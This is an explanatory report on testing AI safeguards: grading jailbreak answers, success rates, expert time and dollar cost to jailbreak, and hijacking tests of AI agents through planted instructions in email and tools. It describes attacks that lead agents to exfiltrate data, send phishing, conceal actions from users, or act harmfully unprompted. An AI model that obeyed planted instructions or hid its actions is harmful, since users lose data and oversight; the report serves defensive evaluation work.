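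Each group of safeguards needs a different kind of test. A red team can attack refusal training and classifiers directly. To test identity checks, someone has to try to open another account after a ban. To test maintenance, the developer has to measure over weeks or months how quickly it finds and repairs new faults. A developer that reports only how long a red team took to jailbreak the model has left much of this list untested. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it can't count bans or daily repairs towards the requirement.

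The principles do not cover measures against theft of the model. To protect trade secrets, they allow a developer to give one evaluator all the details of its safeguards and withhold some from others.

### Writing the request set

Much of the evidence in the third step depends on the request set, because it defines the help that an attacker must not get. Its writers start from a path to harm, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute's guide calls a threat profile. The profile covers the attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, the model's usefulness for each task, and the resulting harm. The writers then draft requests for the tasks where the model could make a difference.

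Testers need a separate set of requests for each harm domain, such as biological weapons or hacking, because Davies's team found that a good result in one domain is weak evidence of a good result in another. Each set also needs to cover the different areas within its domain. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reported that models' performance varies greatly between areas of cyber security. This finding was about capability, but it means that a set drawn from one area of hacking could miss the area where the model is most useful.

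Requests also have to be specific. If a tester asks for help with hacking a company, the model may reply with general remarks that anyone could find in a newspaper, and the tester then can't tell whether the safeguards failed. A better request covers one stage of an intrusion into a particular kind of system, and its writer decides in advance what a useful answer would have to contain. Clymer and colleagues still let red-teamers paraphrase a request, split it into parts or add text around it, because only the information they have to obtain is fixed.

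Subject specialists usually have to write the requests, since a jailbreak expert may not know where most beginners fail in a biological project. They are scarce, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that information about some risks may be closely guarded. UK AISI has also suggested taking prompts from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and AI systems, so that a test of novices doesn't contain questions that only an expert would ask.

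No set of test tasks can include every route to serious harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate work, and therefore hard for safeguards to block. If a red team can't get help even with these, it probably can't get help with the rest of the domain. The argument depends heavily on this inference, and they acknowledge that the developer would have to support the choice of tasks with experiments or expert judgment.

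Testers can use safer proxies for requests that are too dangerous to test directly because a successful jailbreak would produce real instructions. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends proxies that are at least as easy to accomplish as the real harm, taking into account the difficulty that the safeguards add. If a proxy is harder than the real task, a red team's failure shows almost nothing about whether the real task can be done. Proxies also have to trigger the safeguards in the same way as the real requests. A classifier trained to block work on dangerous pathogens may ignore a question about a harmless microbe, so getting an answer would not show that the red team had bypassed the classifier.

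Testers keep request sets secret for two reasons. A detailed list of the questions that a weapons project raises would help someone planning one. A developer that knew the exact questions could also train its safeguards to block them, either deliberately or by accident if the list ended up in the training data. The safeguards would then pass the test but fail to block similar questions. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that does not train its safeguards on the red team's queries, except through the same repairs that it would make in normal use. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the requests were difficult or relevant.

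Testers also need to keep some of the requests hidden from their own red team. In capability tests, UK AISI separates the tasks it uses to develop its methods from those it uses for the final test, which is standard practice in machine learning. Jailbreak tests need the same separation. Suppose a red team develops a jailbreak on 20 requests and gets answers to 18 of them. If the jailbreak then works on 17 of 20 new requests, it is probably universal. If it works on only five, the team has mostly adapted its wording to the requests it knew.

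Finally, testers need harmless requests to measure over-blocking, the share of legitimate requests that the safeguards refuse. A low attack success rate means little without this measure, because a useless system that refused everything would also resist every jailbreak. The most informative harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about a toxin or a security engineer's question about a known software fault, resemble harmful ones. Testers should also include ordinary requests, because borderline cases alone would exaggerate how often most users are refused.

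Over-blocking is easy to miss in a small test. If a classifier blocks one harmless request in 1,000, a test of 100 harmless requests has about a 90% chance of finding no errors. At the same rate, a service that handles ten million harmless requests a day would block 10,000 of them. None of the American draft's nine recommendations on red-teaming addresses this problem, although elsewhere the draft advises developers to weigh the benefits of their safeguards against the drawbacks.

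### Comparing the kinds of evidence

UK AISI accepts several kinds of evidence and recommends that third parties gather some of it or assess what the developer has gathered. The main kinds differ in cost and in the mistakes they tend to produce.

| Evidence | Cost | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | High, often several weeks of skilled work | A few scenarios in depth | The team finds nothing because it lacked time, skill or motivation |
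| Automated search | Mostly computing and set-up, with little staff time per attempt | Very many attempts, but only of the kinds the program can produce | The search misses attacks outside its range, or counts useless answers as successes |
| Fixed datasets | Low, often a few days | Many subjects, and easy to repeat on a new version | The safeguards look stronger than they are, because real attackers adapt |
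| Tests of single components | Moderate, depending on the component | One safeguard in detail | The test misses faults that appear only when safeguards work together |

Expert red-teaming comes closest to a real attack, but it is the easiest test to weaken by accident. Red-teamers may get bored, or may hold back if they own shares in the company and want the launch to go ahead. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring contractors with proven skill at evading safeguards, paying them a bonus for success and replacing those who do much worse than their colleagues. They would add outsiders from a bypass bounty for variety. They would also let the red team start with whichever requests look easiest, although a real novice needs answers in the order problems come up. This makes the system look weaker than it is, which is the safer error, but they warn that tests with too many such choices can raise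 false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

In February 2026, UK AISI reported that automated search, which had previously seemed like a low-cost supplement to human red-teaming, succeeded against the best-defended systems. A developer that relies on human red-teaming alone can therefore no longer assume it has faced the strongest available attack.

Fixed datasets are most useful for comparing versions. A developer can run the same few thousand prompts before and after retraining a classifier and quickly see whether something has broken. A bad score is strong evidence of a fault. But a good score is only weak evidence of robustness, because attackers try something else when a safeguard blocks their prompts.

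Testing components individually reveals weaknesses earlier and more precisely, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The report also notes that safeguards that work correctly alone can fail in combination.

Some components, such as account bans, need their own test. OpenAI switched bans off for UK AISI, so the testers couldn't observe enforcement. Clymer and colleagues split the work between two teams to address this. The evaluators don't ban members of the main team, but they tell them when they would have lost an account and add a time penalty to their scores. A second team sets the size of that penalty by trying to get past the identity checks. Because this team can't break the law, experts estimate how much faster a criminal would be.

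If a developer repairs jailbreaks daily, a test can overstate how much an attacker could achieve. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak may have time to use only a few answers before the developer fixes the fault, but a red-teamer could run through the entire request set in an afternoon. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer therefore repairs the system during the test after 24 hours or three successful requests, whichever comes first. They assume that a novice could use three answers in a day, so the test would be too lenient for a more efficient attacker.

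Testers rarely have time for every method. In 2024 UK AISI described a three-tier approach it was trialling for testing both capabilities and safeguards. The first tier is automated testing, which takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying or surprising, staff spend one to two weeks on partly manual testing and may develop new attacks. If that also raises concern, experts carry out full red-teaming, which can take several weeks. This approach saves money, but experts may never test a system that wrongly passes the automated tests. The institute called such false negatives an open scientific question.

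### Reassessment and the final judgment

The fourth step is to plan further tests after release, because new jailbreaks appear and testing methods improve. The principles call for regular reassessment. UK AISI's earlier post on its own testing adds events that could prompt a new test, such as a major model update, a new tool such as web search, or the discovery of a new way around safeguards. If tests followed only a fixed schedule, a system could go untested for months after one of these events.

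Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous testing because it is hard to estimate how much safeguards have weakened between separate tests. Their red team works throughout the deployment, sometimes for months on one approach, and searches the internet and black markets as an attacker would. Continuous testing is expensive, and a developer could pay for part of it through a permanent bypass bounty.

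In the fifth step, the developer decides whether the work in the earlier steps is enough. It writes a justification, which can be a safety case, that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. UK AISI sees value in having outsiders critique the justification and in publishing a version without sensitive details.

Outside review matters most at this point because the developer writes the requirement, decides what kind of attacker to assume, gathers most of the evidence and judges the result. A developer that assumes an unskilled attacker with only an afternoon to spend can pass its own test without cheating. A reviewer who sees only the red team's results would not notice the weak assumption, but one who knows what attacker was assumed could object before the model goes on sale. This is perhaps the best reason for writing the requirement down first.

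### The American guidance

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the first draft of its guide, NIST AI 800-1, in July 2024 and a longer second draft in January 2025, after comments from more than 70 experts. NIST took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It does not appear to have published a final version. The second draft is older than the Trump administration's reorganisation of the institute, so it may not reflect the successor's priorities.

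The American guidance is voluntary, like the British principles, but is much broader. Its seven objectives begin before training, when the developer forecasts a new model's abilities from similar models already in use. They then cover protection against theft, testing, the decision to release, monitoring and public reporting. Safeguard testing is one of many practices in the guidance, but the developer needs its results for several later decisions.

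The two documents largely agree on red-teaming, but the American draft gives more detail about the gap between testers and attackers. It recommends comparing the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of the attacker. If the red team has less, the developer can compensate by giving it more access to the model or dividing a complex task into pieces. The draft also recommends that developers consider waiving their terms of service and legal liability, so that testers don't avoid an attack for fear of a lawsuit. Finally, it recommends finding the lowest level of access at which the red team succeeds, from an ordinary connection to the model up to possession of its weights.

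The documents differ more in how a developer reaches its decision. UK AISI has the developer start from a requirement and check whether the evidence meets it. The American draft has the developer start from marginal risk, the risk the model adds beyond existing tools. A jailbreak that reveals only what a search engine would find adds little marginal risk, though it may still breach a UK-style requirement. The draft also recommends a margin of safety, because the risk may exceed the estimate once attackers have had more time to learn. The margin should be larger when the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain.

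In response to the first draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), an American civil liberties group, asked for subject experts in red teams and realistic deployment conditions. The second draft recommends both. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, also responded to the first draft. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), it warned that evaluations could create a false sense of security and asked for specific, quantitative risk thresholds reviewed by third parties.

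The second draft acknowledges much of the uncertainty that worried MIRI, describing safeguards as often brittle and noting that few techniques exist for judging whether they are adequate in real conditions. But it still lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. Two developers could get identical results from identical tests and both follow the guidance, even if one released its model and the other held back.

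## Scoring an attack and measuring resistance

After a red team tries an attack on a set of requests, someone grades each of the model's answers, and the team combines the grades into a figure, such as the share of requests the attack got answered or the hours of work it took. Choices at both steps can change this figure a great deal even when the safeguards stay the same.

### Grading a single answer

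UK AISI first published a grading scheme in May 2024, with its tests of five language models already in public use. AISI (2024) measured three things:

- Compliance: whether the model goes along with a harmful request or refuses it.
- Correctness: whether its answer to a question is right.
- Completion: whether it finishes a task, such as a coding challenge.

Completion matters mostly in capability tests. For safeguards, the institute graded compliance and correctness, because a model can comply without helping. Suppose a jailbroken model answers a request for a laboratory procedure with eight steps, and the third is wrong. A grader who only looks for refusals would count this as a successful attack, but anyone who followed the procedure would fail. An answer can also be too vague to use, or answer an easier question than the attacker asked.

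Correctness is hard to grade on harmful requests, and the institute's harmful questions had no correct answers that it could report. So it wrote harmless questions on similar subjects and asked them with and without the attack. If an attack made the model worse at answering the harmless questions, it would probably make it worse at answering the harmful ones too. The institute found no substantial drop in performance, which suggests that its attacks could produce correct answers as well as compliant ones. This evidence is indirect, since a model might answer a harmless question fully and still hold back on a harmful one.

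Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more directly. They needed questions that had known answers but that a model would refuse, so they trained or instructed models to refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions. They also reworded school arithmetic so that it appeared to be about bombs. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. Their "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

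jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

The tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost under a jailbreak, so a fall from 90% to 45% is a tax of 50%. The original accuracy is measured before the model is trained to refuse, and the jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions the model answered. Attacks that bypassed refusals at similar rates had very different taxes. Some barely reduced accuracy, while others reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%.

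More capable models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks, including some developed by British and American government testers, on five of Anthropic's Claude models. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 on its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to rely on this loss in a safety case. But their main tests used multiple-choice questions. In a preliminary test on a longer task for an agent, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%.

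UK AISI later adopted a standard that combines compliance and correctness. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says a strong universal jailbreak must extract forbidden information with "accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model" that has no safeguards, which leaves room for judgement about what counts as close. A helpful-only model can serve as the comparison. If it answers 80% of the questions correctly, a jailbroken system that scores 76% has kept nearly all of that capability, while one that scores 30% has stopped refusing but lost most of it.

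The institute did not use this standard for every result in the report. The report's best-known comparison, between a system that took ten minutes to jailbreak and one that took over seven hours, uses the rate of compliance. AISI cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or usable by a novice.

### Automated graders and their errors

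Grading by hand is slow. AISI says answers to its open-ended science questions typically run from 100 to 400 words, and a large test can produce tens of thousands of answers per model. Testers therefore use another language model, called an autograder or "LLM judge", for most of the grading and have people check a sample.

The institute's 2024 grader for chemistry and biology questions rarely made the worst kind of mistake, accepting less than 1% of the answers that human graders had judged incorrect. It did much worse on partly correct answers. Its agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.52, compared with 0.8 between the human graders themselves. (Kappa is 0 when two graders agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree.) Partial answers matter in safeguard tests because a jailbroken model often gives some of what the attacker wanted.

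Autograders also have systematic biases. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* explains that they tend to give higher marks to models from their own family, to longer answers and to certain styles or keywords. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adds that their verdicts can depend on how the grading instructions are worded, and that autograders are themselves vulnerable to attack. This last weakness is a problem in safeguard tests because an attack that makes the target model write in a strange form may also cause the grading model to misjudge the answer.

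In *Skewed Score* (2025), UK AISI proposed a way to measure these biases during the evaluation itself. The method treats each score as a weighted sum of factors, such as which model wrote the answer, how long the answer is, and whether a person or a program graded it. The weight on the last factor estimates how much stricter or more generous the program is than a person. Because the method is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible values for each weight, which is useful when testers have only a few human grades. The paper's examples use simulated data, so they don't show how biased the institute's own graders are.

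The best figures for error rates in an actual safeguard test come from FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used three automated graders. One scored compliance, one scored relevance to the attacker's goal, and one checked how much of a list of harmful details the answer contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three. Five members of the group's red team then labelled 600 answers by hand.

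The automated graders agreed with the human labels 89% of the time. They wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes, including a third of those in biology. When reviewers rechecked the 84 disagreements without knowing which label came from the human, they reversed the human label in 18 of them. They did not recheck answers on which the human and the grader had agreed, so any mistake that both made is still in the data.

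When graders miss successful attacks, a working jailbreak can go undetected. If an attack works on 90% of requests but graders miss 23.6% of its successes, its measured success rate will be about 69%, and it will fail a test that requires 75%.

False alarms are a bigger problem when a system is well defended. If one answer in 1,000 is a real success, graders with a 2.3% false-alarm rate will also report about 23 false ones. In the sample of 100 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the graders flagged two, and both were false alarms. When testing a strong system, a person therefore needs to read every reported success.

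### Attack success rate

Readers can't interpret an attack success rate without knowing what the testers counted. Suppose a red team tries an attack ten times on each of 20 requests, and 30 of the 200 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 15%. The attack got an answer to 30% of the requests within ten tries if the successes came from six requests, but 90% if they came from 18. In the second case, the team may have found a universal jailbreak.

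In 2024, UK AISI reported both how often a model's first answer complied and how often the most compliant of five answers did. Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking* gives the rates on the institute's private questions as 56% to 100% for one try and nearly 100% for five.

A simple formula connects one try with many. If every try has the same chance of success, p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

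1 − (1 − p)^k

Here 1 − p is the chance that one try fails, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that all of them fail. If p is 1%, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of at least one success. With 300 tries, that chance rises to about 95%.

The number of tries an attacker gets depends partly on the developer's other safeguards. If the developer closes the account after ten failed attempts, the same attacker has only about a 10% chance of success per account. A success rate measured with account bans switched off doesn't account for this protection.

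Every model in a test can be vulnerable even when only a small share of attempts succeed. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that 1.8 million attempts on 22 anonymised models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, a rate of about 3.4%, and that all 22 models were vulnerable.

The formula can mislead when requests differ. Suppose a system always answers one of 100 requests and always refuses the other 99. The average success rate per attempt is again 1%, but an attacker who repeats a refused request 100 times gains nothing. Testers therefore need results for each request as well as the average, and they learn less from ten tries at one request than from one try at each of ten. AISI says it has published a statistical tool called HiBayES for evaluation data grouped this way.

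### What a test with no successes proves

If a red team makes 60 independent tries and none succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. If the rate were 5%, the chance of 60 failures in a row would be about 4.6%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. Statisticians therefore put the upper 95% bound near 5%. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of tries, also gives 5%.

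A 5% bound isn't very reassuring, because at that rate an attacker would have a better than even chance of success within 14 tries. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 tries without a success. Testing on this scale costs money, and AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps a test running where the results are still uncertain and stops it where they are precise enough.

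The bound also applies only to more tries of the same kind. Sixty small variations on one wording may all fail for the same reason, and would then provide little more evidence than a single try. Real attackers learn from refusals and change their approach.

Zhu and colleagues tried to get 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's deployed classifier. Most of their fixed attacks almost never succeeded, but UK AISI's automated search method, which adjusts its attack to the classifier's responses, got 92% to 100% of the requests through, depending on the model. A team that had tried only the weaker fixed attacks could have reported a success rate near zero for the same classifier.

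### Expert time to jailbreak

Success rates are an awkward measure for the best-defended systems because nearly every attempt fails until the red team finds a method that works, and then nearly every attempt succeeds. UK AISI therefore also reports how long experts take to jailbreak a system. This measure has an advantage over a fixed list of attacks because the red-teamers adapt as an attacker would. It is also easy for non-specialists to understand.

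Its main weakness is that one team attacking one system usually produces one data point, and luck plays a large part in any search. As a rough illustration, if a red-teamer has the same chance of success in every hour of work, a single search that took seven hours gives a 95% confidence interval for the true average of about two to 275 hours.

Comparisons between systems are somewhat more reliable when the gap is large. Under the same assumption, if two systems were equally hard to break, the second would still take at least twice as long as the first a third of the time. It would take at least 40 times as long only about one time in 40. UK AISI reported a gap of roughly that size between two systems released six months apart, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it. A reported doubling would be weak evidence that the second system is harder to break.

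Skill and earlier experience also affect the time. The ten-minute result in that comparison came from a weakness that was already public, which the red-teamer only had to find and apply, while the seven-hour result required a new attack. If the same specialist tested a similar system next month, they might need only an hour because of what they had learned, even though the safeguards were no weaker. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, but it's hard to say how much longer without testing novices.

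Automation makes the time taken by an attack harder to interpret, because a program can search overnight unattended. Reporting only the human hours would make the tested system look weak and would leave out a computing cost that some attackers couldn't afford. A useful report therefore states who did the work, what access they had, and how much of the search was automated.

Unsuccessful searches for an attack need separate treatment. If a team gives up after 40 hours, the result is "more than 40 hours", and the time needed to break the system could be 41 hours or 4,000. Entering it as 40 in an average underestimates the resistance of the strongest systems. Leaving it out makes the error worse, because the average then includes only the systems that the team managed to break.

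### The cost of a jailbreak in FAR.AI's leaderboard

Effort can also be measured in money, as FAR.AI did for the AI Security Leaderboard it launched in July 2026. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on several companies' models and published its method in unusual detail, though the leaderboard is not a government test.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500. The group tried all 1,500 on each model in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

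Testing proceeded in stages to save money. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least 12 of 24 new ones. Attacks that passed both stages were then tried on the domain's full set of 72 requests. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 (75%) in at least one domain.

The headline cost is the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found.

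| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-designed attacks | Cost per jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The last two costs are lower bounds. Since the search found no universal jailbreak, the researchers assumed the highest success rate that was still plausible, about three successes in the whole pool, and calculated what a search would cost at that rate. The bound therefore depends on how many attacks they ran, and ten times as many without a success would have made it about ten times higher with the same safeguards. The report gives the same bound, over $14,200, for biological requests on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the search found no universal jailbreak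 there either.

The dollar amounts also depend on how cost is defined. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), put the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24. For the same model and domain, the technical report also gives a more elaborate estimate of $206, which allows for near-duplicate jailbreaks and for the tests an attacker would run to make sure that a jailbreak is reliable. The launch post also claimed that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, which does not fit the report's finding on biology.

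The ranking is much more robust. When the researchers varied the assumptions in their elaborate estimate one at a time, Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break every time, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The attacker's skill mattered more than any of these assumptions. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert-designed ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The cost of a random search is therefore a poor estimate of what a skilled attacker would pay.

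Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because these cost too much to run on this scale. They did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the jailbreaks they counted as universal might not meet UK AISI's standard for strong universal jailbreaks. The cost applies only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Anyone else would have to build similar software or do the work by hand.

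### What a minister could learn from each measure

A minister usually sees one figure in a short briefing. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government's announcement of the Trends Report, followed a claim that "huge strides are being made" with the time the government's red-teamers had needed. Time is a sensible measure of progress on a particular system, but it doesn't answer every question a minister might have.

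| Figure in the briefing | What the minister could learn | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | How often a single attempt gets a harmful answer | How many tries does a user get before the developer closes the account? |
| Share of requests answered within a set number of tries | How much of a harmful project the attack could support | Did anyone check that the answers were accurate? |
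| No successes in a set number of tries | That the attacks the team tried rarely work, if they work at all | Did the team change its approach after each failure? |
| Expert time to jailbreak | Roughly how much skilled work one team needed | What access did the team have, and had it broken a similar system before? |
| Cost of a jailbreak | Which of several models is cheapest to break with the same tools | Is the figure an estimate or only a lower bound? |

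These figures can't be compared directly. A minister who reads that one system took seven hours to break and another cost $278 to break can't tell which is safer. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could use its standard to prioritize models and domains for their limited testing budgets, or require it when they buy AI systems. Setting testing priorities requires only a ranking, and the leaderboard's ranking held up well. A purchasing rule that set a minimum cost in dollars would be riskier, because Grok 4.5's cyber figure changed more than eightfold depending on how it was calculated.

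## Testing AI agents

An AI agent can browse the web, run programs, read its user's email and act through the user's logged-in accounts. A red team that tested one like a chatbot, by sending harmful requests and grading the replies, would miss many of the ways it can do damage.

### How agents change the test

In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party rather than the user. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the vulnerability to an old problem in computer security, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Current agents generally combine both into one input for the language model, and nothing in that input reliably distinguishes the instructions from the data.

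Several safeguards against jailbreaks do little against prompt injection. A classifier that looks for dangerous subjects may allow a request to forward a file, since the request is ordinary and is harmful only because a stranger wrote it. Account bans don't help much either, since the agent runs on the victim's account and the attacker may not have one with the developer.

An agent can also cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot that gives out hacking advice leaves the attacker to carry out the attack. Some of an agent's actions, such as making a payment or deleting a file, may be impossible to undo. The harm a hijacked agent can do therefore depends on what it has permission to do. An agent that can only read a calendar is a much smaller risk than one that can also send money.

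Users can jailbreak agents too, but the jailbreak has to keep working through a long task. If a task has 30 steps and one failed step ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish about 55% of the time. If the jailbreak lowers that rate to 90% per step, the agent will finish only about 4% of the time.

*AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark that Davies helped to write, was designed around this problem. It has 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and an agent scores highly only if it agrees to a task and completes the steps. Leading models of the time often complied without any jailbreak. Simple jailbreaks also worked on agents, and the jailbroken agents kept their abilities. Zhu and colleagues measured a 40% loss on a longer agent task in 2026, so this may not hold for every jailbreak.

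Agents can also do harm when nobody is attacking them, as they did in UK AISI's cyber tests in July 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), separates such cases from hijacking. It reserves the term "control incident" for significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take. Investigators have to establish which kind of incident occurred, because better filtering of incoming email would not stop an agent that broke the rules unprompted.

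### What counts as a successful attack

In a typical hijacking test, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, such as summarising the day's email. The testers have planted instructions for a second, malicious task in the material the agent reads. CAISI counts the agent as hijacked if it completes the malicious task.

Testers run the agent in a simulated environment with a fake mailbox, bank account or code repository. When the agent uses a tool, the simulation returns a prepared or computer-generated response and records what the agent tried to do. A program can then search the record for the forbidden action, such as an email to the attacker's address. Searching for an action takes less judgement than grading an essay on chemistry, but a program that looks for one exact action may miss an agent that does the same harm in another way.

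The record of an agent's actions doesn't show what the user would have noticed. In most scenarios in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an attack therefore succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also concealed it from the user in its final message. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the message from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7. The researchers based the pass mark on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on their own data.

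The extra condition roughly halves the success rate for attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but met all the conditions in only 8.5%. The lower figure is the better measure of attacks that a user reading only the final message would miss. But it understates the harm, because a user who learns that the agent sent away their files has still lost them.

### The first American hijacking tests

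CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, published its first experiments on hijacking in January 2025. Its staff used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, Slack and a bank. The agent they tested ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, which was then one of the models most resistant to hijacking.

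The staff spent several days fixing faults in the framework and added three more serious kinds of malicious task: running a program from an untrusted source, sending away large amounts of the user's data, and sending personalised phishing emails to people the user was due to meet. They often got the agent to carry out all three.

They then worked with UK AISI's red team to develop new attacks for this model. The team developed the attacks on a random selection of office tasks and tested them on tasks it had held back. The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 81% for the strongest new one. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although the team had not written them for those.

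CAISI also showed that an average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious program was both likely to succeed and very damaging. Data theft succeeded less often, but CAISI warned against dismissing it, because its consequences are much worse than those of a harmless email.

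When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success, almost every attack would have succeeded within 25 tries. The smaller rise suggests that some attacks worked easily and others failed repeatedly. An attacker who can send many emails gains a lot by repeating attacks that work only occasionally.

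### The Gray Swan contest

A few specialists can try only a limited range of attacks. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a public contest with UK AISI as the main sponsor. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, whose names the organisers hid during the contest. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers contributed to the $171,800 in prize money. The ten best participants also won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI.

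Gray Swan and UK AISI staff describe the design in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). They wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, rules for the agent and a precise goal for the attacker. In one, a medical clerk agent could access 100 patients' records, and the attacker had to obtain another patient's file. In another, the agent sold insulin at a regulated price, and the attacker had to make it overcharge. Some scenarios were hijacking tests, and in others the attacker was the user.

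An automated judge graded each submission first. Participants could appeal, and according to Gray Swan (2025), UK AISI handled all the appeals that needed human review and helped calibrate the automated judge. The US AI Safety Institute served as co-judge. Appeals are a good way to find successes that the judge missed, because participants can gain prize money by appealing. They are less likely to reveal failures that the judge counted as successes, because the participants who benefit from those mistakes have no reason to report them. The organisers used a stricter automated judge when they later picked attacks for a permanent benchmark.

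The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on, in 1,613 of 110,089 conversations (1.47%), and most often against Llama 3.3 70B (6.49%). Seven of the 22 models remain anonymous at their developers' request, so customers can't look up their results.

Participants broke every model on all of its target behaviours, even though these rates look low. The rate counts every attempt equally, including beginners' first tries and attacks that participants were still adjusting. An attacker needs only one success, and even the best-defended model failed 1,613 times, an average of about 37 times per scenario.

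Five participants tied at the top of the leaderboard with exactly 924 "unique breaks" each. The contest had 22 models and 44 scenarios, or 968 possible combinations, though two of the models joined late. The tie suggests that a unique break means one scenario broken on one model. If so, each of these five people broke nearly every combination within a month.

The contest's successful attacks also made later attacks easier. The researchers tried 4,700 of them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. One try per scenario produced violations in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten tries raised the share to close to 100% for most models. These rates are a fair estimate for an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks, but they exaggerate the danger from someone who starts with nothing. The benchmark results gave no sign that more capable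 models are reliably harder to break.

The paper's table of average success rates gives 27.1% for indirect attacks, 5.7% for direct ones and 12.7% overall, although only about 3.4% of all attempts succeeded. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the table may count only the attacks that participants submitted for judging. In the follow-up contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 8,648 successes made up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions, a gap of almost the same size. The table is still reasonable evidence that planted instructions worked better than direct requests, but its percentages should not be compared with the rates for individual models.

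### The test of ChatGPT Agent

AgentDojo and the contest both used simulated tools, so neither could reveal faults in the software around a real product. CAISI looked for such faults in July 2025, when its staff attacked the released version of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI, these could, under certain circumstances, have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they were logged in.

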